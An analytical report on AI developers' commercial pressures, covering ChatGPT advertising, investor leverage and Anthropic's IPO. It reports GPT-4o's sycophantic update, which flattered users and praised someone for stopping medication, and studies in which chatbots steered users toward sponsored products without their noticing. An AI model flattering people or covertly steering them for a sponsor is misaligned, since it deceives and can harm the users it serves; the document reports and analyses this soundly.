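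| 5 October | Announced ads that appear while ChatGPT makes an image | |
| 21 October | Added 26 countries | 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers |

Most of these dates come from the running updates in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) and from the company's later posts, including *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) and *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Outside counts differ slightly. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, and 20,000 advertisers in late August. The March revenue figure comes from EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate*.

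In early November, Infobae's *OpenAI sumó a Magnite y PubMatic para vender los anuncios de ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also arranged for two ad-technology firms to auction the ChatGPT ad space it could not sell itself. OpenAI still decides where and when each ad appears.

Advertising is growing fast from a small base. Sacra (2026), an investor-research firm, puts OpenAI's total revenue at an annual pace of $40 billion in July, so ads brought in roughly 2.5% of revenue at the end of August. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) cites a Fortune report that OpenAI is on course to book $2.5 billion of ad revenue in 2026. OpenAI also has room to show more ads to existing users. The UK had the highest share of eligible users who saw any ads, at only 45.7%, compared with 43.4% in the US and 27.8% in Mexico, according to data in Digiday's *Six thousand brands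 later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026).

### What became of the five principles

OpenAI published five advertising principles in January. Some are commitments that outsiders can check, and others are closer to statements of attitude.

| Principle | Promise in January 2026 | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission alignment | Advertising always supports the mission and wider access to AI | Free access continues, but the promise is as hard to check as the mission itself |
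| Answer independence | Ads never influence answers, and OpenAI labels them and keeps them separate | OpenAI repeats the promise, and ads now also fill the wait for an image |
| Conversation privacy | Advertisers never see conversations, and OpenAI never sells users' data to them | OpenAI repeats the promise, but its ad system now draws on more information about users |
| Choice and control | Users can turn off personalisation, and some way of avoiding ads will always exist | Personalisation controls and ad-free paid plans remain |
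| Long-term value | OpenAI does not optimise for time spent, and puts trust and user experience above revenue | OpenAI left these two statements out of its main posts on ads in February and August |

The last row calls for some caution, because OpenAI has not withdrawn the January page and still refers to its principles as a whole. But when it went through them one by one in February, its entry on long-term value described how ads help people find products. The same post ends with a list of what "will always remain true", which consists of independent answers, private conversations and user control. The list omits the ranking of trust above revenue, which would restrain the company most as advertising grows.

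OpenAI also uses much more information to choose ads than it first suggested. In January it described picking a product that suited "your current conversation". By the start of the test it was also using past chats and earlier responses to ads. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), its August post on reaching $1 billion, OpenAI said the system might draw on a user's "broader ChatGPT experience", depending on the user's country and settings. This doesn't breach the principles, which always assumed some personalisation and let users switch it off.

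Advertisers can now send OpenAI information. The company offers a pixel, a piece of code that a shop puts on its website to report what visitors do after seeing an ad, and custom audiences, which let an advertiser target a chosen group. Both are standard in online advertising. In February OpenAI promised guardrails against "narrow ads targeting". Custom audiences may strain that promise, depending on how small a group an advertiser is allowed to choose.

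OpenAI seems to have kept its rule against ads on sensitive topics. In January it described the rule as part of "our test", which left room to drop it later, but in October it was still describing safeguards of this kind, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026). It had also brought in two outside firms to help advertisers judge where their ads appear. Advertisers have their own reasons to avoid distressing conversations, so commercial pressure supports the rule here. Finance was not among the examples of excluded topics in January, and financial firms' share of US ad spending on ChatGPT rose from 2% in April to 13% in September, according to Digiday's figures.

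The promise that ads would be relevant looks less secure. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026) quotes Juozas Kaziukėnas, a user who saw a pet-related ad on 10 November while ChatGPT made him an image, in a conversation that had nothing to do with pets. One screenshot is weak evidence, but a company trying to fill unsold ad space will be tempted to accept less relevant ads.

### Hitzig's argument and the replies to it

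Zoë Hitzig, the researcher who resigned over the ads, published her reasons in the New York Times in the week the test began. DT Next in India also published the full essay as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made*. She argues that people have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and that ads drawing on this record could manipulate people in ways nobody yet knows how to detect. She does not think advertising is wrong in itself, and she accepts that AI is expensive to run.

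She expected the first version of the ads to follow OpenAI's rules but worried about later versions, because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She cited Facebook as a precedent. It promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, but under pressure from advertising it gradually abandoned the votes and made private information public.

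Good behaviour in the first nine months can't refute this, because she predicted it. But the way OpenAI charges for ads has changed. Early buyers paid about $60 for a thousand views, so OpenAI earned 6 cents per view whatever the user did next, and could earn more only by showing more ads or raising the price. By the end of August, most campaigns were billed for clicks or other results instead. New Street Research had assumed about $5 a click in forecasts reported by Digiday, though it now suspects that is too high. At $5, an ad earns 5 cents per view if one viewer in a hundred clicks and 10 cents if two do. OpenAI could therefore earn more from an answer that left people a little keener to buy. Altman called the crudest form of this catastrophic, and no public evidence shows OpenAI doing it, but the incentive is stronger than it was in February.

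Hitzig also doubts that the only choice is between ads and an assistant for the rich. She proposes that businesses using AI to replace paid labour pay a surcharge to fund free access, as US telephone companies help to pay for rural lines. Alternatively, OpenAI could keep the ads but give an independent board that includes users' representatives binding power over which conversations advertisers may benefit from. In her third proposal, a cooperative with a legal duty to its members could control the data, as the Swiss health-data cooperative MIDATA does. All three would take some decisions away from OpenAI, whose published principles leave them with the company.

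OpenAI's public defence rests mostly on results. In March it reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said that few people dismissed the ads. In August it said the measures had "remained strong". It gave no figures in either post, so outsiders cannot check these claims, and a trust score would reflect a problem only once users had noticed it. Its staff have also made the case in interviews. Williamson, in *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, spoke to Asad Awan and Benji Shomair, the two executives who run the ads business, and noted that both had come from Meta. Where they used to work is poor evidence of what they will do, but it does mean that the people running OpenAI's ad business know how Facebook's worked.

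NDTV's *OpenAI Researcher Quits Over Ads, Warns ChatGPT Heading Down Facebook Path* reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, was "a little bit surprised" that OpenAI had moved so early on advertising. He did not object to advertising in general, which he credited with paying for much of the consumer internet, but he asked how people could trust an assistant that was supposed to work for them if it also carried ads. He was expressing a doubt, so Google did not break a promise. But his concern also applies to his own parent company, which already sold ads alongside the AI-written summaries in its search engine.

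In February 2026 Anthropic pledged to keep Claude free of ads, and it mocked the idea of chatbots with ads in a television campaign. Altman called the campaign dishonest because OpenAI had ruled out the kind of ads it portrayed. Anthropic appears to have kept its word so far, but it left itself a way out by saying it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit the policy. Hitzig herself points out that Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and a completely different revenue strategy. The pledge therefore costs Anthropic much less than it would cost OpenAI, and it is useful marketing.

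### Flattery and the daily user

An AI assistant can be shaped to increase revenue without showing ads. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon began posting conversations in which it praised absurd business ideas and applauded someone who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April and published two accounts of what had gone wrong, the fuller titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

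Developers train models partly with reward signals, scores that push the model towards some answers and away from others. In this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI concluded that the new signal had weakened the main one, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, but some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy. It released the update on the basis of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

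The role of usage targets is harder to establish. In November 2025 Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times that the winning version had made users more likely to come back each day, and that this counted in its favour inside the company. They also reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had told staff in October 2025 to raise daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Hitzig relies on reporting of this kind when she argues that OpenAI already optimises for daily users. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* adds that OpenAI made the chatbot more flattering despite internal warnings. But the October target cannot have caused the flattering update, which came six months earlier. The record supports the narrower claim that OpenAI valued return visits when it chose between versions, and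 that a more flattering version won.

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it did not measure success by time spent, but did look at whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, because a useful product brings people back. Its advertising principle rules out optimising for time spent but not for return visits. A target for daily users therefore breaks no written rule, even though a model that flatters people might meet it more easily than one that tells them the truth.

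Gizmodo's *OpenAI researcher quits, warns its unprecedented archive of human candor is dangerous* mentions experts who think sycophancy is a deliberate way of hooking users. The quick withdrawal counts against that reading of April 2025, and advertising cannot be the explanation because the episode happened nine months before the first ad. Many users also liked the warmer model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, it restored the old model for paying customers after many people protested. This differs from Doctorow's scheme, in which a platform takes something away from users, because these users were asking for something that may have harmed some of them.

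### Whether sponsorship changes the answers

Two studies from 2026 suggest that a developer could easily slip advertising into its assistant's answers. *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, by Wu, Liu and colleagues, tested models with instructions that set the company's interest against the user's. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much in 83% of cases. When the user had already chosen what to buy, GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative 94% of the time. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so the results show how models behave when told to favour a sponsor. They are not evidence that OpenAI gives ChatGPT any such instruction.

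Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether chatbots can steer people toward sponsored products in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. About 2,000 participants chose an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. With search, 22.4% of participants picked a sponsored book. With a chatbot that tried to persuade them, 61.2% did, and most of them failed to notice any steering. "Sponsored" labels made no significant difference.

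OpenAI's principles call for ads to be labeled and kept separate from the answer. If these results carry over to real purchases, separation provides most of the protection, so newer formats that let users converse with advertisers are worth watching. OpenAI planned from the beginning to let users ask an ad questions, and CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that in September the company began testing business-sponsored agents with selected US advertisers. Talking to a sponsor's agent exposes users to persuasion in a setting where it works well, even if ChatGPT's own answers are unaffected.

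### Claims of hidden quality cuts

Users have also complained for years that models get worse after release. They usually suspect that the developer saves computing power by serving a compressed version, letting the model reason for less time or sending questions to a smaller model. In December 2023, when many people found GPT-4 "lazy", OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model for about a month and had not intended any change.

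Later admissions give the complaints more support. GPT-5 launched in August 2025 with a system that chose between a fast model and a slower, more careful one for each question. The system failed on launch day, and Altman conceded that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". The failure was a malfunction, but it occurred in a system that rations expensive computation.

After weeks of complaints about Claude, Anthropic published a post-mortem in September 2025 describing three separate bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different kind of task, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to one model. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Its own tests had missed the problems that users reported for several weeks.

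A second post-mortem, in April 2026, is closer to what users suspect. Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool, to three product changes. In March it had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits made the program appear frozen. It later called this the wrong trade-off and reversed it. The second change was meant to clear old reasoning from idle sessions, but a bug made it discard reasoning on every turn, which left the tool forgetful. The third, an instruction to write less, made the code worse. Anthropic attributed the first change to delays, not cost, but less reasoning is also cheaper, so outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart. Customers had a weaker product for about a month before the company explained why.

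It is difficult to measure from outside whether an AI assistant has got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) initially reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 98% to 2% in three months. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The earlier version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the later one nearly always answered that it wasn't, so the apparent loss of ability was a change in the model's default answer.

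Chance also makes a decline hard to detect. Suppose a model completes 80% of a user's tasks and then drops to 75%. Detecting that drop by the usual statistical standards would take about 1,100 comparable tasks before the change and another 1,100 after it. Few people keep such records, and users tend to attempt harder tasks as they learn what a model can do. Researchers usually test models through the developer's programming interface, where the settings may differ from those in the consumer app. A developer can also give different users different settings on the same day, an ability Doctorow calls twiddling, so customers who disagree about whether a product got worse may all be right.

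None of the published post-mortems shows a developer secretly degrading a model to raise profit. But they show that quality can fall for weeks without notice, and that developers disclose causes when complaints become loud. A small, permanent cut in quality might never produce enough complaints to prompt disclosure.

### The four constraints on an AI assistant

Doctorow's theory predicts decay where competition, regulation, self-help and employees no longer hold a company back. Of these constraints, competition is the strongest for AI assistants. According to PYMNTS, 80% of people who use AI tools have tried ChatGPT and 48% have tried Google's Gemini, so at least 28% have tried both. People also stayed on Facebook because leaving meant losing touch with friends, which isn't true of leaving ChatGPT.

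Stored memory could change this. An assistant with stored details of a user's work, family and past projects gives better answers than one without them, and a user who leaves loses that advantage. But much of this memory is text that users can copy, and both Anthropic and Google now offer tools for importing memories from a rival. These tools resemble the program Facebook once used to bring people's messages over from Myspace.

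Assistants that act for people may be harder to leave. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* describes an OpenAI employee whose "dot" has learned that his wife likes matcha and which playgrounds his young son enjoys, and suggests a family outing every Sunday. The assistant can also make purchases in the United States. A rival could easily import a list of preferences, but the user would have to reconnect apps, payment details and tasks in progress, and then learn to trust the new assistant with them.

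ChatGPT grew from about 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to 1.2 billion a year later, so the ads have not visibly driven people away. The ads may be mild enough for most people to tolerate, or existing users may find leaving too much trouble. Growth can't show which explanation is right, because new users haven't yet built up anything they would lose by leaving.

Businesses are in a different position, and Sacra estimates that they provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue. A company that connects its software to a model can often test a rival model on its own tasks and move part of its work within weeks, although rewriting instructions and repeating security checks takes effort. It may also buy from several developers at once. Many business customers have staff who can measure quality, and losing one costs OpenAI far more than losing a free user. Doctorow's sequence begins with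 a platform that holds an audience and sells access to it, whereas most of OpenAI's income now comes from customers who pay for the model itself.

This protects free users less than it might seem to, because OpenAI can keep its business plans free of ads, without reducing their quality, while it changes what everyone else gets. Business customers, who would object to ads in their own plans, have little reason to object to ads in other plans. They could even benefit if ad revenue let OpenAI keep their prices down.

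Regulation offers users some protection. OpenAI said that its use of wider context for ads depends on the country, which suggests that local privacy law limits the company. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, as it did over Facebook's privacy changes. OpenAI would therefore take a legal risk if it broke its principles while still advertising them. The risk would be much smaller if it openly rewrote them first, which the law generally allows.

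Users can still avoid some of this degradation. They can pay to avoid ads or block them in a web browser, although blocking is much harder in the phone app. At the start of the test, free users could also turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages. People with suitable computers can run openly published models at home, where no developer can insert ads or quietly change the settings. Running a model at home takes skill and usually gives weaker results, so it puts less pressure on developers than ad-blockers put on websites.

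Employees have had little visible effect on advertising. Tangermann's *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* reported unease among insiders, and Hitzig's resignation drew wide attention, but OpenAI continued on schedule. Skilled AI staff are scarcer than the technology workers Doctorow describes, so they ought to have more power, but one departure doesn't stop a project when enough colleagues are willing to build it.

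### Which stage the evidence fits

For free users of ChatGPT, the evidence best fits the opening of Doctorow's second stage. OpenAI built a vast audience with a generous service and now uses that audience, and what it knows about them, to attract advertisers. Advertisers are getting better terms as the system grows. Infobae reports that OpenAI has lowered its ad prices, and the company keeps adding tools for measuring results. Apart from the ads, the service has not obviously become worse, and most users eligible to see ads had not seen one when Digiday published its figures.

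Doctorow's second stage only partly fits ChatGPT, because his platforms squeeze users who cannot easily leave, and ChatGPT's users mostly can. That limits how much OpenAI can take from them and may explain why it has been so careful about where ads appear. The third stage, in which the owner squeezes advertisers as well, is still remote. Digiday found that advertisers were struggling to turn clicks into sales, so many of them would have little reason to stay if OpenAI raised its prices.

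Doctorow's stages hardly fit OpenAI's business customers, who pay for what they use and can compare suppliers. Nobody sells other companies access to them. If a developer's quality slipped for these buyers, the most likely causes would be a shortage of computing power or a bad engineering decision, as in the cases Anthropic described.

Paying consumers fall between the two groups and may provide the next test. OpenAI has promised that some ad-free plan will always exist, but according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, it left open the possibility of ads on other paid plans. Dots are already available to everyone on Plus, and OpenAI told Digiday it was concentrating on the product before considering ads in them. It also said it does not use what a dot learns to target ads. If OpenAI sold places in a dot's suggestions, the sponsor's product would appear inside the recommendation rather than below it,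 which would break the separation OpenAI promised in January.

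## How investors gain leverage over a developer's goals

Advertising pays for only a small part of what OpenAI spends. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have planned to buy computing capacity years before they can know what it will earn, and they cover what their revenue doesn't by selling shares, borrowing, and making deals with the companies that supply the machines. Each arrangement gives an outsider some influence over the developer. The amount of influence depends on how badly the developer needs the money and whether it could get it elsewhere.

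### The need for money

Anthropic's finances became public in autumn 2026, when it registered for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. It had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year and a net loss of $104 billion. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), about $94.3 billion of that loss was an accounting charge that used no cash. The charge arose because Anthropic had raised money through notes that can be exchanged for shares, and the liability recorded for those notes grew as the company's valuation rose. The business is close to breaking even. The Tech Portal reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on third-quarter revenue of $17 billion.

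Anthropic has committed to spending far more than its annual revenue. In the version of its registration statement filed on 2 November, it disclosed $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Eight days later it raised these figures to $900.9 billion and $70.7 billion. At its third-quarter pace, a year of sales would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the amount due within 12 months.

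Anthropic also can't easily get out of these contracts. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on an earlier draft, put the total at $518 billion and said that about 80% of it either can't be cancelled or must be paid whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. A developer in this position saves little by slowing down. If it holds back a finished model for a month, it loses the sales but still owes its suppliers an average of $5.9 billion.

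OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, so its figures below come from press reports, many of them based on unnamed sources. Most of the figures come from NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), a Turkish summary of American reporting. The computing target comes from Financial Express' *'ChatGPT must be a productivity tool,' OpenAI CEO tells staff*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
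|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | About $10 billion |
| Revenue at a yearly pace | About $68 billion (third quarter times four) | About $50 billion (end of November) |
| Cash | $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September | On course to use up $45 billion during 2026 |
| Computing | $900.9 billion committed, with payments running to 2045 | Target of roughly $600 billion by 2030, as of February 2026 |

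OpenAI is under more immediate pressure than Anthropic. It expects about $35 billion of revenue in 2026 and spends roughly $2.30 for every dollar it earns. Its cash use is about 80% higher than it forecast in February, and by early December it had reportedly found only $11 billion of the $20 billion it was seeking from investors. Anthropic could pay almost two years of its commitments from the money it already has. Investors are therefore in a much stronger position to impose terms on OpenAI, at least for now.

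### Conditions written into funding rounds

OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 funding rounds are the clearest case of investors using money to change how a developer is structured. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports at the time, the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a more conventional for-profit company within two years. In the spring of 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, and disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025.

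Investors objected mainly to OpenAI's cap on their returns. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm, it limited what investors could earn and promised the rest to the non-profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, puts the highest cap at 100 times the original investment. OpenAI dropped the promise when its restructuring replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. Up to $20 billion depended on this change.

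In a May 2025 letter to staff, which Živě.cz's *Elon Musk se může radovat. OpenAI zůstane neziskovou organizací* published in Czech, Sam Altman presented the change in OpenAI's structure as the best way to pursue its mission, not as giving in. One reason he gave was that making OpenAI's services widely available would take hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually take trillions. The letter may well be sincere, but a company that needs this much money will find it easy to believe that whatever investors ask for also serves its mission.

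In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI dropped the part of its plan that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. SoftBank still went ahead with its investment. Its leverage was strong enough to remove the cap on profits, but it did not insist on a complete change of control when public officials stood in the way. The reported conditions concerned OpenAI's legal form, not safety testing or the release of models. Investors who benefit from faster growth may indirectly push a company to loosen its safety rules, but these contracts are not evidence of that.

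### Suppliers who are also shareholders

An investor that also supplies computing capacity can slow a developer's work as well as refuse to provide more money. Amazon and Google each own shares in Anthropic that were worth more than $100 billion at its IPO price, and Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with each of them. Both companies sell Anthropic's models to their cloud customers while building competing ones. CNA reports that Anthropic warned investors that these overlapping roles create incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

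Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic told investors Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see it as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the computing capacity it needs. This forced it to buy elsewhere at higher cost. One alternative was SpaceX, the owner of xAI, with which Anthropic signed agreements worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

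Broadcom, which supplies chips that Anthropic leases, has more direct financial leverage. Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic may pay some of its lease bills by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that the notes normally carry 9% interest, but the rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. Broadcom can then also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. On $10 billion of notes, missing the conditions would cost Anthropic an extra $400 million a year in interest. If Broadcom converted the notes instead, it would receive shares worth about $11.8 billion.

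As far as public reports show, this contract has no terms about safety, and Broadcom may simply want protection against a customer that can't pay. But it makes any decision that reduces revenue more expensive, including a decision to delay a model. Anthropic's managers would have to weigh that penalty even if Broadcom never contacted them about it.

Anthropic has reduced its dependence on suppliers by using four kinds of chip from different makers and planning its own data centres. It told investors that IPO money could give it more choice of equipment and funding sources. OpenAI had much less freedom in 2023, when it relied on Microsoft's servers. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off. Suppliers' leverage therefore changes with the market for computing, and a developer can weaken it by paying more.

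### Staff paid in shares

Start-ups often pay staff partly in shares because they can't afford to match larger companies' salaries. The Harvard Law Review chapter calls employees and suppliers with large stakes "superstakeholders". They want higher profits, as any shareholder does, and they can also bring the company to a halt by withdrawing their labour or their servers.

The chapter applies this idea to the five days in November 2023 when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman and then took him back. Employees had a lot at stake because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares to outside investors. The sale eventually went through in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. After the dismissal, though, investors began to withdraw and considered valuing the shares at zero. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft promised jobs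 to all of them, and the board gave way.

This fits the theory well, but it doesn't prove that money was the motive. Employees also admired Altman, worried about their jobs and colleagues, and complained that the board had not explained itself. The chapter acknowledges that it can only speculate. A better test would compare staff with many shares to staff with few, but nobody has published one. The episode does show that the board could not use its legal power when both the staff and the company running the servers opposed it, whatever their reasons.

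Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. In Doctorow's theory, one constraint on companies is employees who refuse to make a product worse. Owning shares may weaken this constraint, because employees who object to a profitable decision now stand to gain from it. But employees who have sold enough shares to live on can afford to resign. Either effect could be stronger, and Anthropic's staff have not held tradeable shares long enough to tell which is.

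### Going public

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had priced them at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it announced nine days earlier. The sale of about 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, making it the largest IPO on record. The Tech Portal reports that AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, most of them suppliers, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion.

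Public shareholders have almost no direct power over Anthropic. Its founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Shareholders who dislike a decision can only sell. If enough of them do, the share price falls, and Anthropic has to issue more shares to raise the same amount of money, pay its staff or satisfy a note holder. The share price therefore matters to managers even though no shareholder can dismiss them.

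What Anthropic told these investors is hard to reconcile with what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the public. In September he wrote on his blog that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI capabilities. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, although it will admit outside evaluators unilaterally. As he reads it, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves "closing the loop", which means using AI systems to build better ones. He thinks the company played down both the dangers and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

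Mowshowitz's criticism is more credible because he supports much of what Anthropic is trying to do. But lawyers write a prospectus to limit liability, so it can understate a company's ideals, just as a mission statement exaggerates them. Declining to slow down alone is also consistent with Amodei's essay, which called for coordination across the industry. The claim about closing the loop is stronger evidence. If Anthropic believes it will lose without this, its investors now have a written reason to object whenever it slows that work down.

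OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would list in 2027 or sooner, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). On 3 December its president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that OpenAI's "north star" would be "time-discounted revenue", according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg's report of 4 December. Brockman wrote that staff should consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and that most plans should look six months ahead because "two years is an eternity in AI". The reason he gave was that OpenAI would face "increasing scrutiny" of its business results once it was listed.

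Time-discounted revenue gives more weight to a dollar earned sooner. Suppose one project would bring in $100 million after six months and another $150 million after two years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the slower project is worth more today, at about $124 million against $95 million. At 40%, the quicker project is worth more, at about $85 million against $77 million. Research into a danger that may appear in several years, and that no customer will pay to avoid, is worth nothing by this measure at any discount rate.

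Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*, which draws on CNBC's copy of the memo, quotes Brockman asking staff to accept ordinary business discipline but resist any pressures that "get in the way of the mission". He promised to "thread safety and security through everything we do", keep ChatGPT's free version and continue some long-term projects. He also admitted that OpenAI would sometimes build new abilities for paying customers before it could offer them to everyone, and argued that the revenue would later make those abilities cheaper.

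The memo made revenue OpenAI's most important measure in place of weekly users. This mostly swaps one commercial target for another, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI previously ranked its mission above money. But it conflicts in spirit with the advertising principle of January 2026, which put users' trust above revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported on the same day that revenue had stalled nearly 20% below target. That shortfall could also explain the memo, since a private company running short of cash might have sent a similar one.

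Going public can also help hold a developer to its word. A company that misleads shareholders can be sued, so it has to describe dangers it might otherwise leave out. Nearly a third of Anthropic's draft prospectus dealt with risks. UDN's *OpenAI：上市前拚衝高營收* reports that Friar said on the day of Brockman's memo that OpenAI would hold back any model it thought too powerful to release, and that it had to be able to make this promise in person to customers, regulators and governments. Investors who fear a scandal may want OpenAI to keep that promise.

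### Amoral drift with numbers

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described how the stock market could change a company against its own shareholders' wishes, which they called amoral drift. They rejected Milton Friedman's view that companies should pursue only profit. They argued that shareholders also breathe polluted air, and that a company can often avoid causing harm more cheaply than anyone else can repair it afterwards.

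Suppose a company with social aims has several million small shareholders, each with one share worth $100. A bidder who would abandon those aims to raise profits offers $110 a share, on condition that a majority sells. If the bid succeeds, anyone who refused is left with a share worth $105 in the changed company. Each shareholder would give up $30 to keep the company as it is. In a vote they would all reject the bid, because each would gain $10 and lose something worth $30. But the bidder does not hold a vote, so each shareholder decides alone whether to sell.

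| What the other shareholders do | If this one sells | If this one refuses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few sell, so the bid fails either way | Keeps a $100 share | Keeps a $100 share | No difference |
| Enough sell, so the bid succeeds either way | $110, minus the $30 loss | $105, minus the $30 loss | Sell, by $5 |
| This one sale decides the result | $110, minus the $30 loss | Keeps a $100 share | Refuse, by $20 |

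The last row almost never applies. If the chance of casting the deciding sale is one in a million, and the bid is otherwise as likely to succeed as to fail, selling gains a shareholder about $2.50 on average and refusing gains two thousandths of a cent. So everyone sells, and the company abandons aims that every shareholder wanted it to keep. With these numbers, refusing makes sense only for a shareholder with at least an 11% or so chance of deciding the result, which would require a very large holding.

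Directors who want to keep their jobs can adopt the more profitable policy before anyone makes a takeover bid, which raises the share price and leaves a bidder nothing to gain. Hart and Zingales add that many directors believe they have a legal duty to maximise the value of the shares, so they may drift even when no bidder exists.

A founder who wants to prevent this can write social aims into the company's charter, give some shares more votes than others, or put a foundation-style board in control. All three take power away from dispersed shareholders. Most of the five developers have such an arrangement. A bidder who bought every publicly traded share in Anthropic would still not control it. The founders of Meta and Alphabet hold voting majorities, and Musk controls SpaceX. OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, and its non-profit appoints the directors.

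Hart and Zingales's original theory of amoral drift can't explain much of what AI developers have done so far. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy nine months before it had any public shareholders, and OpenAI removed its cap on profits while it was private. The theory also depends on shareholders who care about harm but feel no responsibility for the result, while the investors in private AI developers are mostly large funds and technology companies that chose to invest for the return.

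The Harvard Law Review chapter argues that the two companies guarded against the wrong people. Both insulated their boards from shareholders but gave large stakes to staff and suppliers, whose cooperation no voting arrangement can secure. The chapter suggests paying employees more shares when the company meets safety goals. It also discusses bonds that the company need not repay if it keeps to its social aims, and cheap loans that turn into shares if it abandons them. Shareholders who pushed the company into abandoning those aims would then see their own stakes shrink.

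The chapter discusses several difficulties. Someone has to measure safety, and a board that has drifted from the company's stated goals would measure it too generously. Many of the worst dangers might appear long after the usual three-year period for awarding shares. The special loans need lenders willing to accept a poor return, and few such lenders could supply tens of billions of dollars.

### Whether only profit maximisers stay at the frontier

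Some writers on AI safety go further and claim that a leading developer cannot choose its goals. They argue that only large technology companies and investors can provide enough money to build the best models. These funders would be foolish to pay for a model that its developer might refuse to release for ethical reasons, so they favour developers that convincingly pursue profit. A developer that puts safety first loses its computing capacity to one that doesn't. Every company still at the frontier must therefore behave like a profit maximiser, they conclude, whatever its founders believe, and outsiders should expect little from its charter or safety policies.

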